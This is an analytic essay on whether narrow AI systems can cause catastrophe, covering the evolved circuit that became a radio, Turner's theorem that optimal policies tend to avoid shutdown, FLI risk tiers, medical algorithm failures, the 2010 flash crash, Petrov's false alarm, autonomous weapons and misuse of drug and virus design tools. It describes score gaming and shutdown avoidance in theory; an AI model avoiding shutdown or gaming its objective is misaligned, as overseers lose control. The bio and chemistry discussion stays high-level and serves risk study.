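A narrow search can reach outside its official boundaries. Krakovna describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a configurable circuit board. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. The designers had thought of the problem as one about a single circuit board, but signals from other electronics in the room could also affect a circuit's score.

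The same thing is harder to imagine with AlphaZero, because its practice games took place in a simulation where only the rules of chess determined the result. The algorithm that produced the radio also had no foresight. It kept whichever circuits scored well, and one of them happened to use the neighbours' signals. Still, the case shows that the task's boundary has to exist in the process that produces the score as well as in the designer's description of it.

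### What Turner and colleagues proved

The coin example uses one goal and one set of numbers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reached a more general result by asking what the best policy would usually look like if nobody knew the goal in advance.

A hypothetical robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to permanent shutdown. The right path leads to a room where the robot can settle permanently in spot A or spot B. The robot tries to maximise its average reward over the long run, so it heads for whichever of the three endings has the highest reward. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the endings in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so the robot should turn right in the other four. With 99 places to settle instead of two, it would choose shutdown under only 1% of the arrangements.

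The general proof also swaps rewards between states. For any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best ending, a swap produces another set that makes some other ending best. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, for every possible set of rewards, at least as many of the swapped versions favour that action as favour the alternative. Their corollary 6.14 states that policies which maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular resting state when others are available. A shutdown is a resting state with no way out, so these policies tend to avoid it.

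They also give a formal definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. E means the average over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room with two places to settle has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

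Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but leaving the scoring unspecified. In one position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Staying alive is therefore best under most scoring systems, including many that have nothing to do with eating dots.

The theorem makes Omohundro's conclusion more precise and shows why that conclusion doesn't cover a chess engine. The theorem's claims about shutdown apply only if the decision process includes a shutdown state and the agent's actions affect whether it ends up there. A model made only of positions and moves meets neither condition. In that model, "power" could only mean power over the board, such as keeping a queen, which leaves more ways to continue the game. An engine may be very good at preserving that kind of power, but it still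 won't act to prevent being switched off.

The proof is also limited to perfect policies in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely act perfectly in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Their method counts every permutation of the rewards equally, whereas engineers choose rewards for a reason. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that gains power in their sense would take it from people.

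*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work on the theory. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that don't have to be optimal, as long as someone can change their goals by adjusting a parameter. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued formally that an agent which learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. However, Turner has also argued that reward is not what trained systems optimise. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome, an uncertainty that matters a great deal for general agents but not for a chess engine.

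### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre proposes a simpler test than writing out a decision process for every new product. He reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, a combination that only humans have at present. If a system lacks one of the three, he thinks people can probably manage it, with effort. He compares such a system to a chainsaw, which can hurt you but has no purposes of its own, and a system with all three to a pet tiger.

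The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns this idea into a score. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, defines the three properties like this:

- Strong autonomy means carrying out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight.
- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody specifically trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones.
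- Strong intelligence means matching human experts on the tasks the system does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

A system's risk tier is the number of properties it has, from 0 to 3. The institute would leave tier 0 alone and require safety audits before anybody deployed a tier 1 system. Developers of tier 2 systems would have to register them before training and get official approval for a numerical limit on the risk of major harm. Tier 3 systems would need permission before training, plus a mathematical proof that people could control them and switch them off. Tier 4 is based only on computation and covers systems that use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. The institute would prohibit these until countries agreed to lift the limit.

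The institute assigns tiers to AlphaFold, GPT-3 and o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model). It mentions image classifiers and self-driving cars only as examples of particular properties, so their tiers below are inferred from its definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier that matches experts | No | No | Yes | 1 (inferred) |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | 1 |
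| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Depends on how well it drives | 1 or 2 (inferred) |
| GPT-3 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

A classifier that does worse than the experts would drop to tier 0. The self-driving car is harder to score, because a car that matched expert drivers would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence. Aguirre treats it as narrow and autonomous. He would keep it under existing road regulations and reserve the strictest legal liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

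The o3 score depends on what people attach to the model. On its own, it answers questions. With software tools and permission to work unsupervised for hours, a similar model could also count as autonomous, which would move it up to tier 3. Aguirre warns that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A chess engine has much less of this problem, because it could do nothing with a web browser if someone attached one.

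The test works fairly well as a rough guide to loss of control, since the three properties overlap with the five abilities. But it counts properties and ignores the field in which the system works, so it ranks some systems wrongly if the aim is to prevent mass deaths. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is one of the institute's examples of both strong generality and strong intelligence, which would put it in tier 2 with o3. A specialised model that matched the best virologists at designing more infectious viruses would score only on intelligence, so it would be in tier 1 with the X-ray classifier, and its developer wouldn't have to register it before training.

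Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system would also fall below the limits on computation. By his estimate, training AlphaFold took only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as training GPT-4.

### Testing a system against its scope

People also know what a specialised system is for, so they can test whether it does that job safely. This argument does not depend on the system's goals or plans.

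Aguirre distinguishes a system's scope and behaviour from its results. A top chess program will predictably play chess, but nobody can predict its every move, since anyone who could would be able to beat it. General-purpose AI can be unpredictable in all three respects. For instance, developers trained GPT-4 to predict text, and it acquired many abilities they hadn't intended or foreseen.

The maker of an X-ray product can list the patients, machines and diseases it covers, then draw a sample of scans that fits the description. Suppose testers pick 3,000 scans at random from the hospitals that will use the product and find no dangerous errors. They can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous errors is below about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 3,000 scans is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The Swedish mammography trial was a far more ambitious test of the same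 kind.

That calculation doesn't work for a chatbot as a whole. There is no complete list of what people will ask it to do, so testers can't draw a random sample. They can measure how often it gives bad medical advice or helps with a cyberattack, but they can't infer much about one from a good result on the other, and neither result covers a use nobody has thought of.

This is a real advantage for specialised systems, but it's smaller than it sounds. The pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals had a clear task, and KataGo has an even clearer one, yet ordinary tests missed the weaknesses of both. Testing on a random sample guards fairly well against chance failures, but poorly against an opponent searching for the one strange position that breaks the program.

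Some jobs are also broader than they sound. Aguirre notes that driving looks like a single task, but doing it reliably enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the real world. The situations a car may encounter are nearly as open-ended as the things people may ask a chatbot.

Tests also measure only what the testers choose to measure. A program that designs poisons could pass every accuracy test and be dangerous because it is accurate.

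### Why misuse and accidents remain possible

The argument about loss of control is very strong for classifiers and chess engines, and it extends to any system whose model, actions and goal all stay inside a closed task. It is weaker for systems that are narrow only in that they do one job. A self-driving car, for example, has more of the five abilities than a chess engine does, because its sensors detect people and its body can hit them. It still lacks long-range plans and any way to resist a recall, so a permanent escape remains far-fetched.

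Deliberate misuse is different because a person can supply whatever the software lacks. The person already understands the world, has a plan, can act physically and has a reason to avoid being caught. They need the system only for the expertise they don't have. Aguirre makes a similar point about powerful AI tools in general. Today, somebody who wanted a new chemical weapon could in principle hire a team of chemists, but they would have to find the money and persuade the team to commit a crime. Software that does the chemists' work removes both obstacles, and it doesn't have to be general to do so. Certain biological models might give this kind of help, but a system that scores X-rays doesn't.

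A system can cause an accident without any of the five abilities. A program that compares one number with a threshold can start a disaster if people have connected its output to something powerful enough and left too little time to intervene. How bad the result could be depends mostly on what the program is connected to.

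## How much harm can a specialised system do, and what limits it?

The easiest case to calculate is a system connected to nothing but a doctor's screen. A rough upper limit on the deaths its mistakes could cause is:

H = N × e × s × T

Here N is the number of people the system assesses each year. The added error rate, e, is the number of extra mistakes per person compared with not using the system. Severity, s, is the average number of deaths per mistake, and T is the number of years until somebody discovers the problem. If N, e or s changes over time, the total is the sum of each year's N × e × s.

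Suppose one program reads 100 million cancer screenings a year and misses one extra cancer per 1,000. Nobody notices for a year, and one in five of the missed cancers causes a death that earlier treatment would have prevented. All these inputs are assumptions, chosen to be pessimistic but not absurd. They give:

100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 1 = 20,000 deaths

That would be a terrible medical disaster. Ten million deaths would take 500 times as many.

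### Looking for a factor of 500

The number of scans, the error rate and the severity of each error all have upper limits. If every woman in the world aged 50 to 69 had a mammogram every two years, there would be roughly 400 million a year. A classifier can't miss more cancers than screening would otherwise catch, which is about five per 1,000 women, judging by the Swedish mammography trial. Each missed cancer can cause at most one death.

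| Input | Assumed value | Rough ceiling | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenings per year | 100 million | 400 million | 4 |
| Extra missed cancers | 1 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 | 5 |
| Deaths per missed cancer | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1 | 5 |
| Years until discovery | 1 | 5 needed to reach the total | 5 |

The four factors multiply to 500 only if a program misses every cancer in every woman for five years. Clinics that normally found five cancers per 1,000 would find none, and would notice within weeks. A large error rate shortens the time until discovery, so the two can't both be at their maximum.

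A small error can last longer. In the worked example, cancers that appear between screenings would rise from the Swedish trial's 1.76 per 1,000 women to 2.76. A region that screens 100,000 women would have about 276 of these cancers instead of 176. That is far more than chance could explain, but somebody would have to count the cases to notice the increase.

For years, nobody in England counted missed breast screening invitations. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019), the health secretary told Parliament in May 2018 that a computer algorithm had failed to invite an estimated 450,000 women to their last screening, starting in 2009. Public Health England had found the problem by chance, during a separate analysis related to a clinical trial. NHS England told the auditors that its national performance data was unlikely to reveal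 omissions on that scale.

The first estimate, reported in Postelnicu's *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds*, was that 135 to 270 women might have had their lives shortened. Even the higher figure is six per 10,000 missed invitations, because most women who miss a screening don't have cancer. Officials later cut the number of women affected to 122,000. An independent review found that much of the problem was confusion about the age at which invitations should stop, and it attributed only 5,000 missed invitations to the IT systems. The case is therefore poor evidence about algorithms, but it shows that a gap in a national programme can go unnoticed for nine years.

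### An algorithm that reached millions of patients

Real health algorithms have already operated on the scale of the imaginary one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

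The program calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for extra care, and prompted doctors to consider extra care for other patients above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the top-3% threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

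The bias came from the training label, which was each patient's future medical costs. The program predicted these costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions made Black patients seem healthier than equally ill White patients. In a simulation without this bias, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

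Doctors did little to correct it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. On 25 October 2019, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned one of these products. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that its algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model predicted cost very well, but the regulators' concern was discrimination.

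A federal rule prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Health organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes the government's enforcement plans as unclear.

The number of people scored is a poor guide to how much harm the bias did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or 800 million people, over a wide area. Tools that score 200 million people reach a quarter of that number, but most of those people never came close to qualifying for extra care, and those the bias excluded still had their ordinary doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't estimate how many people died as a result, so we can't quantify the severity, though it was certainly far below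 one death per error.

### A sepsis alarm that hospitals kept using

Sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection, can kill quickly, so missing a case is dangerous. In 2018 the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

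*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested one such model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed sepsis in 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays that involved it, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to a summary from NHLBI, a US government health research institute.

Only 12% of the alerts were correct, partly because sepsis is uncommon. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis, and the model caught 22 of them. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the other 934, or about 159, so 22 of its 181 alerts were correct.

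Researchers also measure such models by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had used billing records and the time doctors began treatment, which made the task easier because doctors had already spotted those cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was less useful to hospitals.

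Without the model, there would have been no alerts for the patients in the 1,709 missed cases either, and doctors were still examining them, so these cases are not all added errors. The model did harm only where the absence of an alert falsely reassured staff or a false alarm took their attention from another patient.

Individual doctors were badly placed to notice the problem because they saw alerts one patient at a time. The problem also continued after it was discovered. Epic released a new version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure and beat the original at all four. When it was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. In August 2025,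 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan results. In the formula, T should therefore run until people stop using the faulty system, which may be long after they discover the fault.

### One product, one set of mistakes

A model with fixed weights gives the same scan the same score wherever it runs. Suppose five hospitals use different programs, each of which misses 10% of cancers independently of the others. If a patient with cancer takes the same scan to all five, the chance that every program misses the cancer is 1 in 100,000. If all five hospitals use the same program, the chance is 1 in 10, because running it again on the same scan adds no information.

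Even competing products fail together more often than this simple calculation predicts. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied three commercial systems on each of eleven collections of text, images and speech. On one set of spoken commands, the systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

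Improvements rarely helped the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, cases that both rivals had got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only about 10% of those it did fix.

Different models may fail the same people partly because they share training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often. Greater accuracy may also make models' errors more alike, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a group of decision-makers can make worse choices overall by sharing an algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

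Some of this is disputed. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline, and that the analyst's choices can make the effect almost disappear. If some recordings are hard to hear, three well-designed systems will all fail on them for that reason. Toups and colleagues deliberately didn't adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They also found that dermatologists' diagnoses of skin images coincided even more than those of AI models, so replacing software with people wouldn't necessarily bring more variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, though it accepts that using several equally good algorithms provides more information.

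In cancer screening, overlapping errors don't change the expected number of deaths, because each error still affects one patient. But they remove a second opinion, and they may take longer to discover because no hospital has different results to compare. Simultaneous errors are more dangerous when the affected systems depend on one another. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals on the same day. No AI was involved, but any widely used AI product that receives automatic updates could fail in the same way.

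### How a selling program sped up a market crash

The formula for H adds up separate errors, so it can underestimate the harm when systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs did this, and the damage grew much faster than addition would suggest. These programs followed fairly simple rules and were not modern AI.

According to the reconstruction US regulators published that September, a large investor started a program at 2.32 pm to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Its designers presumably expected high volume to mean plenty of buyers. But high-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them, so the program sold faster.

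A simplified calculation shows when such a loop grows out of control. Suppose traders resell each contract r times within a minute. Every contract the program sells then adds 1 + r to the volume, so the program sells 0.09 × (1 + r) more contracts in the next minute. If r is 5, that is 0.54 contracts, and the effect fades. If r is 15, it is 1.44, and sales grow by 44% every minute until something stops them. The program's instructions are the same in both cases, so testing the program on its own wouldn't reveal the difference.

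During one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some briefly sold for a penny. The Dow Jones index reached its low about two minutes after the pause, down almost 1,000 points for the day. Prices had largely recovered by about 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

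The regulators emphasised one selling program, but US prosecutors later argued that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. On either account, connections between ordinary programs produced a market-wide crash too quickly for people to intervene. The losses were financial and people could reverse many of them, so the crash wasn't a planetary catastrophe. A simple interruption, such as the five-second pause, can break a loop without making any of the programs smarter.

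### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system used infrared sensors and computers, not modern AI, but it identified missile launches from patterns of light, a job that a classifier might do today. The usual explanation for the error is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that the system's designers hadn't anticipated.

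The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Much of the story comes from Petrov himself, who spoke about it publicly only years later. He had no authority to launch missiles, and Soviet leaders might well have reached the same conclusion without him, so we can't be certain that he prevented a nuclear war.

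Still, the alarm shows how a single error could reach the planetary threshold. In the screening example, N had to be in the hundreds of millions because each mistake affected only one patient. One false alarm could have contributed to tens of millions of deaths, because governments had already built the missiles and prepared to fire them at short notice. Petrov doubted the warning system because of what he knew about how a superpower would begin a war, and the system's infrared data included no such information.

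### Triggers and the dangers behind them

One way to tell whether software is dangerous in itself or only a trigger is to imagine removing it. The Soviet satellite computers were a trigger, because the missiles people had already built would still have been there without the computers, and something else could have set them off. But if a program designs a weapon that nobody could otherwise make, removing the program also removes the danger.

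This distinction affects where to look for a remedy. People can make a trigger safer by improving the software, but also by adding a delay, requiring a second source of evidence or reducing the stockpile behind it. Triggers can still be dangerous, because even a tiny increase in the chance of a catastrophe can add many expected deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new warning program raised the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points a year, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. The program would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, five times the total in the screening example.

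*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a 2026 Live Science opinion article by an AI researcher, similarly argues that the most worrying systems are incomplete ones with narrow objectives, the ability to act and access to critical infrastructure, which are not necessarily the smartest. On this view, the danger depends on what people let these systems control. The article also argues that the damage would be limited, because a cyberattack could badly disrupt rich countries, but large parts of the world are only loosely connected to the internet and would carry on.

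The article's example is less convincing. It cites Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips. That AI has a narrow goal, but it isn't a specialised system, because it would need very broad abilities to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Governments mostly say that people will keep control of nuclear launches. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions but that people would remain in charge. Later that year the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Most of the debate now therefore concerns the steps before a decision, such as which sensor readings AI highlights and how it presents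 them to a leader who may have only minutes to decide.

Supporters argue that AI could combine data from more sensors, reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. Critics reply that nobody has training data from a real nuclear attack, so developers must rely on missile tests and simulations. A model trained on unrepresentative examples may learn the wrong patterns, as the pneumonia networks did when they recognised hospitals instead of disease. Faster systems may also leave leaders less time to question a warning if both sides feel they must keep up.

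An even larger share of alarms would be false here than for sepsis, because attacks are rarer. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. If AI made false alarms 100 times rarer, the chance would still be only about 50%.

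A second system with the same accuracy helps much more. If its errors are independent of the first system's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. When both sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 99%. That benefit disappears if both systems run the same model, or models with the same flaw, because they will be wrong together. Two warning systems built on shared training data might therefore not provide this protection.

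Keeping a person in charge has similar limits. Petrov could check the alarm against ground radar and his knowledge of strategy, but a leader who sees only a summary from the system that raised the alarm has much less to check it against. The doctors in the care-management study had medical records and far more than a few minutes to decide, and they still corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias.

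### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is harder to describe as a trigger, because the software and the explosive are in the same machine. It selects and attacks targets without further human approval, and can do so with specialised software that recognises vehicles or people and steers the weapon towards them. Grey and Segerie treat it mainly as a misuse risk, because it removes human oversight from decisions to kill.

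The harm formula still applies to weapons, where N is the number of weapons, s is the number of people each one kills, and e is now the rate at which they work as intended. Large values of N are now plausible. Ukraine alone says that it produced more than two million drones in 2024, although human pilots guided most of them. Ten million small autonomous drones that each killed one person would reach the planetary threshold without general intelligence.

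Somebody would still have to buy, arm, transport and launch the drones, while the other side shot them down, jammed their sensors or took shelter. Probably only a government would have the resources for this, and governments already have other ways to kill on that scale. But drones might reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. A massacre on that scale normally takes thousands of soldiers, some of whom may refuse, whereas a small group could in principle launch a fleet of autonomous weapons. How much this raises the risk depends at least as much on politics and production as on the quality of the classifier.

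Autonomous weapons could also start a fight that nobody ordered. Some military analysts fear a "flash war", in which two automated forces react to each other as the trading programs did in 2010. A pause would be harder to arrange between enemies than on an exchange, and nobody can cancel a strike afterwards. This is a reason to limit how quickly and how far such systems may escalate without approval, even if each weapon identifies its targets accurately.

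Militaries also see advantages in autonomous weapons. A drone that steers itself can keep working after an enemy jams its radio link, and supporters hope that better target recognition will spare civilians. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by 2026, and government experts negotiating in Geneva are due to report to a review conference in November.

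## Can a specialised model in biology or chemistry be dangerous enough?

Software that designs molecules or proteins is the strongest counterexample to the idea that narrow systems are safe, because somebody who wanted to make a weapon might find its designs useful. The software outputs a file and isn't connected to any weapon. Most of its users are looking for medicines, and it has no long-range plans or means of resisting a shutdown. But in cases of misuse, as Grey and Segerie point out, the AI may work exactly as designed while a person supplies the harmful intent.

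### What biological design tools do

A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences. Some tools predict things such as the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation. With others, the user specifies a property and the model proposes a protein that should have it. Similar programs in chemistry propose small molecules that might become drugs.

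Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail when scientists test them in a laboratory. AI tools still speed up research, because testing a batch of computer designs is much faster than inventing each one by hand.

A specialised model makes the same predictions whatever the user's purpose, and the facts that help medicine can also help someone cause harm. A drug company wants to know which molecules are poisonous so that it can avoid them. Vaccine developers want to know which mutations would help a virus evade the immune system so that they can prepare for them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that malicious actors could use such predictions to engineer a more dangerous virus.

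Many biological tools pose little danger of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that help people design, engineer or optimise biological material, and mostly leaves aside those used for harmless classification or quality control. An X-ray classifier would fall in the second group.

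However, a model's type alone doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. A program that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous is also a classifier, and its design can be as simple as CheXNet's. It is more worrying than CheXNet only because it predicts toxicity instead of pneumonia.

### The drug-discovery model with its objective reversed

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, a scientist at a small American drug-discovery company, and three colleagues showed that software for finding medicines may need little change to find poisons. Their program proposed new molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. Within hours the program had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly poisonous.

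Bengio and colleagues describe the modifications as trivial. The researchers themselves wrote that they had worked on such software for years without thinking about how anyone might misuse it. They had designed the scoring with good intentions, but a user could change it without rebuilding what the model had learned about chemistry.

Urbina and colleagues ran the experiment entirely on a computer and made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would have been stable, possible to manufacture or as toxic as predicted. Chemical weapons existed long before AI, and the lack of a new molecule rarely stops anyone from making them. The experiment is good evidence that people can redirect a narrow model, but weak evidence that doing so makes mass killing much easier.

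Another reason to doubt that chemistry alone could cause a planetary catastrophe is that a poison doesn't copy itself, so an attacker who wants to harm many more people generally needs much more of it. An infectious disease can spread without further help. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than eight million new cases in the 23rd round of transmission. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but a small release could in principle cause a global disaster, which makes biology a more serious test than chemistry of the argument that narrow AI is safe.

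### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had written complete genomes for working viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* describes how the team used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA roughly as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text.

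According to CAS, a chemical information service, the researchers built nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 viable viruses. The purpose was medical. A mixture of the AI-designed viruses could kill bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus used as a template, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported that no AI had previously generated an entire genome.

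The result came sooner than many specialists had expected. Earlier that year the US National Academies had concluded that no available AI tool could design a new working virus, largely because the necessary training data didn't exist. That judgement is still persuasive for viruses that infect people. To predict whether such a virus would spread, a model would have to account for human cells, the immune system and how people pass on infections, and there is far less data linking all of these to a virus's genetic sequence.

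Testing is harder too. The team could tolerate a 95% failure rate because bacteriophages have tiny genomes and grow quickly in laboratory dishes. CAS says that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and screen rises much faster than the cost of computing. If only one design in 10,000 worked, a project that built 300 would probably not produce a working one.

Bengio and colleagues call the experiment the first genome-scale case of generative AI design, and they stress that the virus infects bacteria. They also say that some models can generate designs for new pathogens more harmful than natural ones. Such a design is a prediction, and the bacteriophage results suggest that most such predictions fail. Still, it's no longer safe to assume that AI can design only parts of a virus.

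Evo's biological risk is the same whether it is classed as narrow or general AI. Much like AlphaFold 3, it is a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues count some biological foundation models as general-purpose AI, but Evo can't write an email or plan a trip.

### How many tools cause concern

In 2025, RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced biological tools. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. The other 29, about half, were in neither group.

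Bengio and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5%) were fully open source. Anybody can download an open-source tool, and its developers can't take it back. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11 tools, had any safeguards.

These figures describe what the tools can do and who can get them, but not how likely somebody is to use one to hurt people. A "Red" tool could be very useful for one step in making a weapon and leave every other step just as hard. The index also describes the tools at only one point in time, and RAND is now building an observatory to update the assessments as new tools appear. A 2026 review from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described recent progress in these tools as steady and incremental.

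Developers can leave data on dangerous pathogens out of training, limit who can use a model, or train it to refuse certain requests. Bengio and colleagues warn that many of these measures have had little testing and that users can remove them from models they have downloaded. NTI proposes "managed access", in which developers match the level of access to the risk and check that users have a legitimate purpose.

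It may be hard to get all developers to do this. A handful of companies make the leading chatbots, but *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that many research groups in different countries make biological tools, so voluntary agreements are less likely to work. GovAI also questions whether computing power is a good guide to a biological tool's risk, although some proposals set a lower computing threshold for such models.

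### From a design to an attack

To infect anyone with a pathogen designed by a model, somebody would still have to obtain materials and equipment, make the pathogen, produce enough of it and release it, all without being caught. A better design may make less difference than it seems to, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of four stages: design, laboratory work, production and release. If each stage depends only on success at the one before, the chance of completing all four is

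0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

A perfect design tool would raise the first number to 1 and the overall chance to 1 in 1,000. That's a tenfold increase, but 999 attempts in 1,000 would still fail. If the attacker planned to use something that already exists, the tool wouldn't improve the chance of success at all, because there would be nothing to design.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out severity. A design tool could make an attack deadlier without making it more likely to succeed. If the tool doubled the expected deaths from a successful attack, it would double the overall risk.

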